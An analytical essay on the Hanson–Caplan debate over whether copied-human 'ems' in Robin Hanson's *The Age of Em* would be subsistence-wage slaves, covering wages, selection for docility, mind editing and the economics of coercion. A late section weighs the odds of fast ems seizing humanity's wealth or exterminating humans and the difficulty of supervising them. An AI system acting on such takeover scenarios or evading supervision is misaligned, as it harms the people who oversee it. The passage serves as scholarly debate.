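# Bryan Caplan's objection that Robin Hanson's subsistence-wage ems would be miserable slaves

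## The em economy and what Caplan objected to

*The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a future economy in which copied human minds do nearly all the work. Hanson calls such a copy an em, short for "brain emulation". He expects ems to earn barely enough to keep themselves running, but thinks their lives could still be decent. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and colleague, replied in a series of blog posts that firms would pick docile people to copy, that humans would own the copies as slaves, and that owners would threaten them with pain to make them work. The two argued on and off from June 2016 to mid-2017.

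To make an em, technicians would scan one person's brain in fine detail and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes the result as a device that closely mimics the signals in that brain, so the em starts with the person's memories and mental habits. In his scenario, nobody understands the brain well enough to make more than limited tweaks to it. Ems are therefore recognisable people, which is why Hanson applies ordinary economics and psychology to them. The technology is a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found meaningful progress only in small organisms such as worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, responded to public excitement by explaining that nobody has yet uploaded even a fly.

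### How copying pushes pay down to running cost

Suppose one em costs $5 an hour in hardware, energy and upkeep, and a very good tax lawyer earns $100 an hour. While copies of this lawyer are scarce, each can still charge close to $100, and the surplus of about $95 an hour leads to more copies. Clients bring their most valuable work first, so each further copy does slightly less valuable work. If every thousand extra copies lower the value of an hour's work by $1, then at 50,000 copies an hour is worth $50, and a new copy still earns ten times what it costs to run. Copying stops being profitable at 95,000 copies, when an hour of legal work brings in $5. By then the earliest copies also earn $5 an hour, because any client can hire an identical mind at that rate.

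That $5 is the em's subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run it. If running costs halve, the lawyers keep the difference only briefly, because copying resumes until their number reaches 97,500 and pay falls to $2.50. Economists call such a population Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

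If an em lawyer and an em janitor each cost $5 an hour to run, they end up with about the same pay, and skill no longer earns a premium. Hanson infers that an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does, because lawyers would no longer cost more. Caplan quoted this passage on the economics site Econlib the day Hanson's book came out.

Hanson attaches two conditions to all this. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves into new openings, and ems must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. The first is easy to meet when one willing lawyer can be copied into 95,000. The second could fail if politics intervened with a minimum wage or a cap on copying. Hanson told Gizmodo that a jurisdiction with a minimum wage would fall behind its competitors, and that businesses would evade the law with hidden copies. He thinks a cap on copying would require strong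 global coordination and extensive surveillance.

In his chapter summaries, Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of running cost, once technicians have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful tweaks. A reviewer at Bayesian Investor complained in May 2016 that it matters whether ems earn 1% or 50% above subsistence. An unsigned commenter, evidently Hanson, replied under the review with a guess that 10% is typical, a margin of 50 cents an hour for the copied lawyer.

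The em economy doesn't start until an em costs less to run than a person costs to employ. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips of the Nvidia H100 class. Hanson's scenario assumes this cost has collapsed.

Caplan accepts the wage mechanism. He thinks Malthus's model has failed for biological humans for centuries, but with copyable minds it "finally comes into its own". He rejects Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month, but his more serious complaint is about what life would be like for the ems.

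### Poor without hardship

Hanson argues that ems could be poor without suffering as poor humans usually do. An em has no biological body, so it would not have to endure hunger, sickness or grime. It would spend its leisure, and usually its working hours, in virtual reality, where comfort and beauty are cheap and software can prevent direct violence. It would work long hours, perhaps twelve in its own day, but automation would have taken over the dullest jobs, and most of the remaining work would be at least modestly challenging. Hanson also argues that low status should hurt less where nearly everyone is poor than where most people are rich.

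Hanson says ems could retire very cheaply by slowing down, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A copy that costs $5 an hour at its working pace costs half a cent an hour at a thousandth of that pace. Slowing down lowers the cost per calendar hour but not the cost per hour of experience. The retiree benefits because its savings earn returns by the calendar while it spends them slowly. Hanson's typical em works at about a thousand times human speed and could slow to human speed when it retires. But he also guesses that the whole em era lasts only a year or two, so that retiree would experience only a year or two before whatever comes next. Many ems would not get even that, because most ems in his scenario are temporary copies that end after finishing a short task. He thinks they would regard this as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying.

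Hanson concludes that poor ems "need not suffer". This claims only that their suffering is avoidable, which implies that someone would decide whether they suffer. Caplan raised this problem in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post now on his blog Bet On It. He asked why the ems' creators would not threaten them with the same hardships that Hanson listed as ones they could escape.

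Caplan was also unimpressed by Hanson's reminder that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. He wrote that middle-class parents would feel worse if they were told their child faced the same fate. Hanson replied that he had said the fact was worth remembering, not that readers shouldn't worry.

### The objection and its history

Caplan's objection consists of three claims. Firms would choose docile people to copy, meaning people disposed to obey and serve without complaint or resistance. Humans would own the copies as slaves and control their actions, income and pain. Owners would threaten and inflict pain to get more work from them.

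The claims about docility and pain are slightly at odds. Caplan wrote on Econlib in late July 2016 that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners need not spend resources to "torture and scare them into compliance". So the better firms get at selecting for docility, the less reason they have to cause pain.

Hanson's book appeared on 1 June 2016, and Caplan published a post listing ten criticisms within days. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan on Age of Em*. He wrote that he had been careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves, and had only suggested that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. Caplan defended the claim about pain in a rejoinder on Bet On It the same month.

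Hanson then asked Caplan, in *My Questions For Bryan*, to rank the book's accuracy against what other social scientists would have managed. Caplan answered on Econlib on 16 June 2016 that he would put it at the 20th percentile. He put the share of Hanson's details that are wrong at 90% or more, assuming that firms would pick "robot-like" people and enslave their copies. Hanson thought that docility hardly mattered to most of the book and challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan did, and lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson tallied the same verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%, but about half of that came from Caplan's seeing ems as robot-like, and without those disagreements the figure was 31%.

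Caplan had pointed Hanson to the economics of slavery, and Hanson read up on it and published a review, *The Future of Slavery*. On 3 July, Hansen (2016) criticized the review in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calling it too quick and some of its statements wrong. Around 19 July Caplan (2016) set out his reasoning in five steps. A day later Hanson summarized the dispute in *Caplan Debate Status*, where he said he was surprised that a libertarian colleague had such a dark view of competition. In October, as Caplan reported on Econlib that month, the two debated at the Soho Forum whether robots will eventually dominate the world. Around July 2017 Hanson returned to slavery in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, after reading a collection of advice that slave owners in the American South wrote for one another.

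Part of the July exchange was about what Caplan had claimed. Hanson opened his review by attributing to him the view that "all ems would be fully slaves with no human personality". Caplan replied that he could not remember writing that. He said instead that a "large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves", and that these would have "little human personality". This allows for some free ems and some personality in the rest, so a few counterexamples would not refute it. Hanson had grounds for the stronger reading, though. He quotes Caplan's notes on the five pages as saying, without qualification, that "ems own nothing".

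"Miserable slaves" is a summary of Caplan's objection, and he does not use the phrase in his original critique, his rejoinder or his July posts. He comes closest in a ten-point assessment on Econlib from about 10 June, where he writes that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

### Misery only if ems can feel

Caplan doubts that ems would feel anything. He wrote in July that for anyone who shares this doubt, his scenario is "a great outcome", because people would gain enormous wealth and have nothing to fear, and an em under threat would feel no more than a sheet of paper going through a shredder. In his first critique he hoped that the age of em would come, though he called it "astronomically unlikely".

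Caplan's objection is therefore conditional. He predicts how firms and owners would behave, and that behaviour would make ems' lives wretched only if ems can feel and are not just very productive machines. Caplan does not hold the premise that ems can feel, but takes it from Hanson's book for the sake of argument.

Hanson says that he makes no philosophical claims about minds and that he uses words like "people" for ems because the alternatives would be unreadable. Caplan doubts this because, by his estimate, only about 2% of the book concerns biological humans, and he thinks a true agnostic would have given them half. Hanson answers that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan finds that bizarre, since on Hanson's own account they become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight.

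The page count is weak evidence, since an author may just find ems more interesting. Hanson's closing evaluation is much better evidence, because he says there that the em world does well by "utilitarian criteria of how many creatures find their lives worth living". Trillions of programs without feelings would not raise that count. Caplan seems right that the book assumes ems have experiences, at least where Hanson judges the em world rather than just forecasting it.

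Caplan offers very little support for his doubt that ems would be conscious. In the June assessment, he asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious but doesn't argue the point further. One reader wondered whether he was siding with Roger Penrose and John Searle, who, as the reader understood them, hold that computers can never be conscious. Another, Dan Hill, asked under the July post which component of a human mind an engineer would leave out to get an em without consciousness.

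Hill's question has some force, because "simulation" is the wrong word for an em. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those outputs. An em is designed to reproduce those dynamics. To deny that it is conscious, Caplan has to hold that consciousness requires something about a living brain beyond its causal organisation. Some people hold that view, but Caplan gives no argument for it.

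Doubt about whether ems are conscious does not rule out his prediction about pain. A faithful em would plead and work harder under threat if the person it copies would have done so, whether or not it felt anything. Owners who agreed with Caplan about the shredder would have no moral reason to hold back, so if he is wrong about consciousness, ems would suffer most where his opinion is most common.

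## Who would be copied, and who would own the copies

In July 2016 Hanson complained that Caplan would not explain why ems would be docile slaves. Caplan answered with an argument in five steps:

1. Most people will not see ems as human, so legal systems won't either. Human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, and people feel it only mildly for other animals.
2. When the first ems appear, humans will decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. If neither morality nor law stops them, they will follow their own interest, and slavery will be one of their options.
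3. Without those barriers, a selfish owner has only one reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is poor information about what each worker can do.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner can make a few dozen copies, see what they achieve when their lives depend on it, and hold all other copies to that standard under threat of pain.
5. Human control will not loosen later. Treating ems well costs more and more as the em economy grows, and docile ems, like farm animals, won't organise a rebellion.

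The third and fourth steps concern whether using force would be profitable if the law allowed it. The rest of the argument is about who gets copied and who has power over the copies.

### Picking docile people

Caplan objected on Bet On It that Hanson applies findings about ordinary people to ems, even though he expects firms to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He asked why firms would not pick the most "robot-like" candidates, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. This is a fair point about method, since findings about the average person may not hold for a thousand people chosen from billions. Caplan (2016) added that no standard academic theory predicts which people firms would copy.

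Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that ems could be more submissive than us and still be recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand all these people by analogy with ourselves.

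Hanson also denied that docility makes people productive, saying that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Both men agree that competition would favour whatever mix of people, tweaks and training yields the most work per minute. Caplan answers that employers trade docility off against other traits today only because they have few candidates, and that they would not need to if they could choose among billions. Hanson replied in July 2017 that acting, music, sport and writing already work this way. A few stars, who could in principle be anyone alive, supply the whole world, and they are not especially docile.

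The stars are good evidence that extreme selection need not produce meek people. But they sell their own work and keep the income, and buyers in that market have no reason to reward the traits of a good slave. Prices in a slave market would be better evidence. Hanson looked at research on slave prices in the American South and found nothing specifically on docility. He did find that buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, and less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell them than for those whose owners had been forced to. Both findings suggest that buyers wanted to avoid troublesome slaves, even if they couldn't measure temperament.

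Caplan thinks the advantage of docility is obvious. In *Robin's Turing Test* he pointed out that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", whose job was to make them docile. Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would outrank every other trait only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, free ems would outcompete slaves, who would be either rebellious or too docile for creative work. This is a good reply only if some ems are free, and Caplan expects humans to own every em from the start.

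Employers in an em economy lose one supposed reason to prefer docile workers. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2017 post attributed to Caplan the view that employers like docile workers because they don't ask for high pay. But an em that refuses the going rate doesn't get to exist, so once pay has fallen to running cost, pushy copies earn no more than docile ones.

### How much of the book depends on docility

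Hanson maintained on Overcoming Bias that low wages, fast growth and the practice of training a few copies and using many do not depend on how docile ems are. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan tested how much of the rest of Hanson's book depends on docility. He used a random number generator to pick five pages (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) from the parts on economics, organization and sociology, and gave verdicts on 23 passages.

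Many of Caplan's verdicts followed from his picture of ems as robot-like. Hanson expects copies of the same person to form "clans" that look after their members. Caplan saw no reason for robot-like ems to do so, because they would belong to their owners' teams. Hanson suggested that ems, who never fall physically ill, might claim mental illness to escape social pressure. Caplan replied that robot-like ems would not make excuses. His verdict of 80% was rough, and he admitted that he didn't quite know how to score the exercise.

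On Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four passages: one where Caplan disputed the use of a word, one that Caplan said he could not judge, and two that Hanson thought he had misread. Of the other 19, Caplan accepted 7 and disputed 12, which gave Hanson his 63%. Six of the 12 disputes rest on ems being robot-like. Excluding those leaves 6 of 19, Hanson's lower figure of 31%.

The 31% figure favors Hanson, because it assumes that Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six passages. Leaving them out gives 6 disputes in 13, or 46%. But Hanson traces two more disputes to Caplan's belief that humans will own everything, including the ems. If Caplan gave up that belief too and accepted those passages, he would dispute only 4 of 19, or 21%. The sample is small, and Caplan called three of the seven passages he accepted "very vague". Still, eight of his twelve disagreements come from the docility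 and slavery claims, so he seems right that those claims are crucial to the book's social detail, though the audit gives no evidence that they are true.

### Making docile minds by editing them

An owner might not need to copy docile people. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, pointed out that technicians in Hanson's scenario can make small changes to em minds, and argued that even crude changes could have large effects. Stimulant drugs already help people focus on a task. In an em, software could produce the same effect in a single brain region, with no body to damage, and strengthen it whenever the em got distracted. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and reload a saved version of any that went wrong.

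Alexander's second example was "wireheading", which means stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. In an em this would take a line of code instead of surgery. If a boss controlled a worker's reward centre, Alexander wrote, the worker would be in a more abject condition than a slave. Such workers might never want to think about anything except their current task.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander had too little respect for how human minds work. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help with that. Hanson added that Alexander himself, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding medical job, was the sort of person an em economy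 would copy largely unchanged.

This is a reasonable answer on stimulants, but Hanson said nothing about the reward switch. A boss who controlled it could reward useful breaks and friendships too. The switch would also weaken Hanson's best evidence about selection, which is that top performers today aren't docile, because owners could copy the most brilliant and stubborn people alive and install obedience after the scan. Hanson's defence then depends on his assumption that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than limited tweaks. He claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era, and offered no long-term assurance.

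### Volunteers and the first owners

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. On Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the first people scanned would be high-earning volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. The most promising young children would soon follow. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argued that either the first people scanned are volunteers who see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will.

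The dilemma shows that Caplan cannot assume everyone regards ems as mere machines, because few successful people would give up their lives to become a machine. But volunteers can be wrong about how others will treat them. A thousand people who believe an em is a person can live among billions who don't, and the majority elects the legislators. A volunteer could demand a contract that guaranteed good treatment, but the em could enforce it only in a court that recognised ems. People who are already dying might accept the risk because they have little to lose. The young children could not give meaningful consent, so the argument from volunteers doesn't protect them.

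Hanson concedes that the volunteers may not matter much. He says he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery won't change. If the law came to allow slavery and even one productive em were a slave, he writes, its copies "could fill a whole slave sector". He therefore thinks the important question is which arrangement gets the most out of workers.

This also weakens Hanson's appeal to history. He notes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10% of the population of the Roman Empire and the American South. He included that passage among those he was correcting, and the figure is much too low for the South. The 1860 census counted nearly 4 million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states. In any case, most slaves in history came from war, which limited the supply in a way that copying would not.

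Falling wages would give ems some protection from enslavement. While copies of the tax lawyer are scarce, each earns a surplus of about $95 an hour, which goes to the em if it is free and to its owner if it is a slave. Once that surplus shrinks to 50 cents, owning the em is worth very little unless force gets more work out of it. A commenter on Hanson's slavery review noted that at a margin of 0.1%, even very cheap monitoring would use up the gain. The temptation to enslave ems would therefore be strongest at the very beginning, when Hanson expects existing laws against slavery to hold. Those laws would protect ems only if courts counted ems as people.

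### Whether people would feel for ems

After a lunch with Caplan in July 2016, Hanson tried to summarise his colleague's view. He wrote that Caplan sees sympathy, even between strangers, as a huge influence on how people treat one another, and listed nine things Caplan would expect in a world without it. Caplan marked two correct, five partly correct and two wrong. Caplan agreed that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would have earned as free workers, because free workers can threaten to quit. He denied that the United States would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow, since there are also prudent reasons not to. He also denied that most of the world would be slaves.

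Hanson had assumed that Caplan expected people to treat ems about as harshly as they treat most mammals. Caplan replied that he expects worse treatment, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters", because people feel so differently about animals and machines. As evidence, he cited the television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn that a seeming human has machinery inside.

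In July 2017 Hanson tried to settle the matter with survey data from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website had compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Across 2,399 completed surveys, a single factor, named Experience, accounted for 88% of the variation in the capacity ratings. It covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six other capacities. A second factor, Agency, covered capacities such as planning and self-control and accounted for 8%. Reluctance to harm a character had a correlation of 0.85 with Experience and only 0.26 with Agency.

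Hanson inferred that people judge minds by adding up many weak clues, and that what a creature is made of would be just one of them. Ems would talk and act like people with feelings, so people would soon credit them with feelings. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a larger survey would show the same for fictional robots who act very much like people, such as those in the TV series *Westworld*.

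Caplan declined because he distrusted any single paper on so odd a topic and doubted that survey answers predict behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. When he read the study, he was amazed that Hanson had cited it. In *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, he pointed out that the robot Kismet scored almost zero on Experience in the study, below a dead woman. He offered to bet up to $500 at even odds that an em would score under 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a fetus scores about 0.5.

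Hanson answered in *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests* that people had rated Kismet low because it really was bad at most of the listed capacities. The survey described a machine that communicated by gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles". Hanson is probably right about Kismet, but the study can't settle the dispute for either side, because Kismet was the only machine among the 13 characters and was both artificial and limited. A survey would need to include a machine that behaved like a person to separate the effect of being artificial from the effect of being limited.

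Hanson also offered to bet anyone $10,000 at even odds that two factors would explain over 80% of the variance in the next such survey with at least twice as many characters, and that neither would be about what a character is made of. Psychologists have since disputed the two-factor model. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), Weisman, Dweck and Markman argued from four large studies that it may describe how people tell different beings apart, but not how they divide up mental life. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) lists rival schemes with one, three and five dimensions. These disputes do little to weaken Hanson's case about ems, which only needs an account of how people tell beings apart.

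A bigger difficulty for Hanson is that people can recognise a mind and still enslave it. He acknowledges that slave owners often rated their slaves lower on many capacities at once to avoid blame. Owners of ems would have the same motive.

### The bets on rights for AIs

Caplan preferred to bet on laws. He offered to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay him at once, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either legal change happened while both men were alive. Hanson did not accept.

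So far, the legal treatment of AIs favors Caplan's view over Hanson's. As of late 2026, no country has given an AI a legal right to quit, and the Thirteenth Amendment does not cover AIs. But no ems exist, and current AI systems are not copies of anyone, so this is weak evidence about how the law would treat a copied person.

Opinion research gives Hanson more support. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 people in 2021 and 2023 and found surprisingly high moral concern for AI welfare. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that 19% of respondents in the 2023 survey thought some AI was already sentient, and that most people think sentient AIs would deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans. It also describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people's moral concern rose significantly after a short conversation with a chatbot that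 argued that harming a digital human is as bad as harming an ordinary one. That counts against Caplan's remark that Hanson is unlikely to soften people's attitudes. But people also think farm animals deserve some consideration and farm them anyway, so Caplan's doubt about surveys still applies.

### Whether humans would stay in charge

Caplan's last step is that humans would keep the control they start with, but in his first critique of Hanson's book he argued that they might lose it quickly. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over that year would be about 40%, which is roughly what a hundred generations would give. In October 2016 Caplan reported that Hanson had said in their debate that there was a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he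 had meant at most 30%.

Caplan exempts his own scenario because he thinks docile ems would pose no serious threat. This last step in his argument depends on how thoroughly ems are selected for docility. If docility cut the takeover risk to a tenth, or 0.05% per generation, the chance of a takeover in a single human year would still be about 5%.

Human owners would also find it hard to supervise ems. At a thousand times human speed, ems would live through about eleven months while an owner slept for eight hours. Caplan compares human owners to chief executives, who don't follow the details of their firms but are ultimately in control. But chief executives rely on managers who can use their own judgement. Human owners would need em managers who could do the same, and Hanson doubts that extremely docile ems could. If those managers took over, they might keep the ems below them as slaves.

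## Whether threats of pain would make ems work better

Hanson notes in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain to motivate workers, and infers that it works badly on them. Caplan answered on Bet On It that employers avoid pain because free workers would quit. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used it freely on slave labourers, because the penalty for quitting was death.

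Both explanations fit a modern office, where the work is complex and the staff can leave. Early British factories are a better test, because much of the work there was simple. In *Why Were Workers Whipped*, Chwe (1990) built a model in which employers inflict pain on people with bad alternatives, and used it to explain why factory overseers beat children but not adults. If only the difficulty of the work mattered, overseers should have beaten both. Whether employers beat workers also depends on the law, and *The Last Legally Beaten Servant in America*, a law journal article, explains that American employers could once lawfully strike their servants.

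Caplan is right, then, that we can learn little about slaves from the rarity of pain among free workers. But this doesn't show that pain would work on people doing difficult jobs. Hanson thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and he asked who believes torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he believes it would if they couldn't quit.

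### What an owner could learn from copies

Caplan expects threats to work better on ems than they did on human slaves. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill 90% of the workforce. Caplan thinks this is why slave owners also offered cash and better treatment. An em's owner could avoid this by testing a few dozen copies and demanding from the rest only what those copies had achieved.

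Setting a quota from the output of test copies works only if luck plays a small part in the job. Suppose 40 test copies of a tax lawyer, working under threat of death, each finish between 18 and 22 tax returns a day. An owner who demands 18 will punish almost no copies unfairly, but one who demands 22 will punish most of them, because even identical copies have good and bad days.

Hanson's *Oarsman Pay Parable* makes a related point about galley rowers. A boss who can see each rower can whip anyone who slacks, but one who sees only the ship's speed has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If the boss learns only when the ship arrived, he can't separate the rowers' effort from the effects of wind and weather, so they have little reason to row hard. Heavier punishments help, but if wind and weather affect the arrival time enough, even the heaviest won't motivate the rowers.

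Workers also know things their boss doesn't, which gives them some slack that economists call an information rent. Hanson accepts that testing copies would reveal an em's general ability, but says most information rents in modern jobs come from knowledge of the particular situation. If the tax lawyer reports that a client can't save any tax, the owner doesn't know whether that is true or the lawyer barely looked.

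Copying helps the owner more than Hanson allows. The owner could give the same client's file to a second copy and compare the answers. Hanson says occasional checks might be enough if the penalty is large, and repeating one job in fifty would add only 2% to running costs. That would work for tax returns, but not for a manager whose decisions depend on months of dealings with colleagues, because those would be expensive to repeat.

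### Stalin's nuclear scientists

Caplan's main example of terror making people do difficult work is the Soviet atomic bomb. He says that Stalin's top scientists couldn't flee, "worked like dogs" and quickly reached their goal.

The scientists had good reason to be afraid. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* reports that Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who later ran the project, warned them that they would all go "into the cellars" if the foreign intelligence they were using turned out to be a deception. A review of the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* says Beria carried a list of physicists to execute if the bomb failed. The history blog Weapons and Warfare says that after the successful test in 1949, Beria reportedly gave the highest awards to those he would have shot first. Holloway thinks this story may be apocryphal but says it reflects how the scientists felt.

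Stalin also offered the scientists large rewards. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded a meeting at which Stalin worried that scientists lived badly and were too modest to notice. Stalin said the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with their own cars and dachas (country houses). Someone at the meeting also questioned whether four leading physicists were working for the good of the motherland. After the test, Kurchatov and the chief weapon designer, Yulii Khariton, received cash, cars, dachas and free education for their children.

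One of the four physicists, Pyotr Kapitsa, did quit the project at the end of 1945, after complaining to Stalin about Beria. He lost his institute the next year but was not shot.

The project's speed may also have had causes other than fear. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists, and that spies supplied very significant information from the British and American projects. Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. The Soviet crash programme took four years, from August 1945 to August 1949. American scientists, who could resign and had no stolen designs, took a little under four years after President Roosevelt told them to go ahead in October 1941. The comparison is rough because the United States was much richer,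 but it provides no evidence that terror made the Soviet scientists faster.

People doing simpler work were treated most harshly. According to the review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, at least half a million prisoners mined uranium or worked in construction. That figure looks too high for any one time, because Holloway's total for 1951 is roughly 500,000 miners, prospectors and builders in all, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany. But prisoners clearly did much of the digging and building. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, adds that haste led managers to neglect workers' health and safety.

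Soviet prison laboratories, known as sharashkas, are a better example for Caplan. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber in one after his arrest in 1937. Inmates couldn't resign, and managers could send them to a labour camp. But they ate much better than camp prisoners did, and good work could win their release, so these laboratories also combined fear with reward.

The Soviet cases show that frightened people can do brilliant technical work, but not that fear improved the work, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it. Caplan says ordinary Soviet and Nazi labour camps produced little because their main aim was to crush enemies. This explanation fits the Nazi camps better than the Soviet ones, whose managers had production plans to fulfil.

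### Four ways to use a slave

Hanson thinks that even legal slavery would not usually mean constant pain. In his review of the economics of slavery on Overcoming Bias, he treats control over a person's actions, income and pain as separate property rights, and describes four ways in which an owner can use them:

- Under full control, the owner dictates the work and commonly enforces orders with pain. Examples are picking cotton and digging in a silver mine.
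- Under mixed control, slaves decide many details themselves, rarely suffer pain and keep some of what they earn. Household slaves often lived this way.
- Under debt, slaves choose their own job and home but owe the owner a fixed payment, a share of their income or both. This was common in Southern cities.
- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often on credit.

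Hanson says that full control suits simple work, and that owners treated artisans and household slaves better because their jobs were complex. A resentful craftsman can do damage that nobody traces, and fear makes it harder to think. He expects most em jobs to be complex, so full control would be inefficient for them. Mixed control and debt suit such jobs better, but Hanson thinks owners would gain little by combining them with slavery, because slavery hurts motivation.

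Caplan instead thinks owners were kinder to household slaves because people sympathise with those they see every day, and kinder to artisans because owners didn't know how much an artisan could produce. His explanation for artisans is hard to separate from Hanson's, since bosses usually can't tell how much a worker could produce in a complex job. They disagree about how much of that ignorance copying ems would remove.

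Hanson's history also needs some correction. He suggested that Southern planters didn't convert their slaves into debtors either because credit markets failed or, more plausibly, because full control was especially productive on plantations. The economic historian Bradley Hansen objected that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped planters buy slaves. Those markets lent to planters, not to slaves, so his objection doesn't fully settle the question, but it makes Hanson's other explanation more likely. That explanation would mean that pain did raise output in the cotton fields. Hansen also found it odd to count indentured servants, who sold their labour for a fixed term, as temporary slaves. Including people who signed a contract makes Hanson's milder categories of slavery look more benign.

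### Effort and care

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea offered a more precise version of Hanson's claim in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). He argued that pain and close supervision suit work that mainly needs effort, while ordinary rewards suit work that mainly needs care. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred bonuses to the whip, though nearby mines did not. Even galleys with the best arrangement of oars needed skilled oarsmen.

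Fenoaltea explained part of this by the effect of strong emotion on performance. Anger makes people better at physical tasks but not at mental ones. He also cited a claim that only 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. The figure almost certainly comes from the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, and later historians found little evidence for it, so it doesn't strengthen Fenoaltea's argument.

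Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2009) gives Caplan more support. In its model, workers have no savings, so an employer can't fine them and has to pay a bonus whenever output is high. The employer can also spend money on "guns", which stands for anything that makes refusing the job worse. Coerced workers accept smaller bonuses, which saves the most money for employers who want a lot of effort and would otherwise pay bonuses often. In the model, coercion always increases effort, and workers with the worst alternatives are coerced the most. Free ems on subsistence wages would have little money to lose in fines and no better alternatives, so they seem to be the kind of workers the model predicts employers would coerce most.

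The word "always" depends on the model leaving out secret sabotage and the way fear clouds workers' thinking. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coerced workers neglect skills that would make them more valuable to their current employer, because being more productive there leaves them worse off. They suggest this is one reason coercion is rare in work that needs care. An em's owner could partly avoid the problem by training one willing em and enslaving its copies, though the copies would still have to keep learning on the job.

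### When slavery pays at subsistence

For most of history, slave owners profited by taking the difference between what workers could earn and what it cost to keep them alive. Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) that this difference vanishes once a population is Malthusian. A free worker then costs little more than a slave and is probably less trouble, so "the ownership of human beings becomes pointless".

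Some evidence supports Domar's view that owners have more reason to coerce workers when workers are scarce. In *Was Domar Right*, Klein and Ogilvie compared 11,349 Bohemian serf villages as they were in 1757 and found more coercion where land was plentiful relative to labour. But all these villages were already part of a serf society, and none had anything close to the unlimited supply of workers that copying ems would provide. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that plentiful labour can also encourage coercion, because it leaves workers with worse alternatives and gives employers more people to use their guns on.

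Suppose an em costs 100 to run, a free em earns 100, and guarding a slave costs 2. A slave who produces as much as a free em brings in 100 but costs 102, so the owner loses money. Since the owner can't gain by seizing wages above upkeep, slavery is profitable only if coercion raises output by more than 2%.

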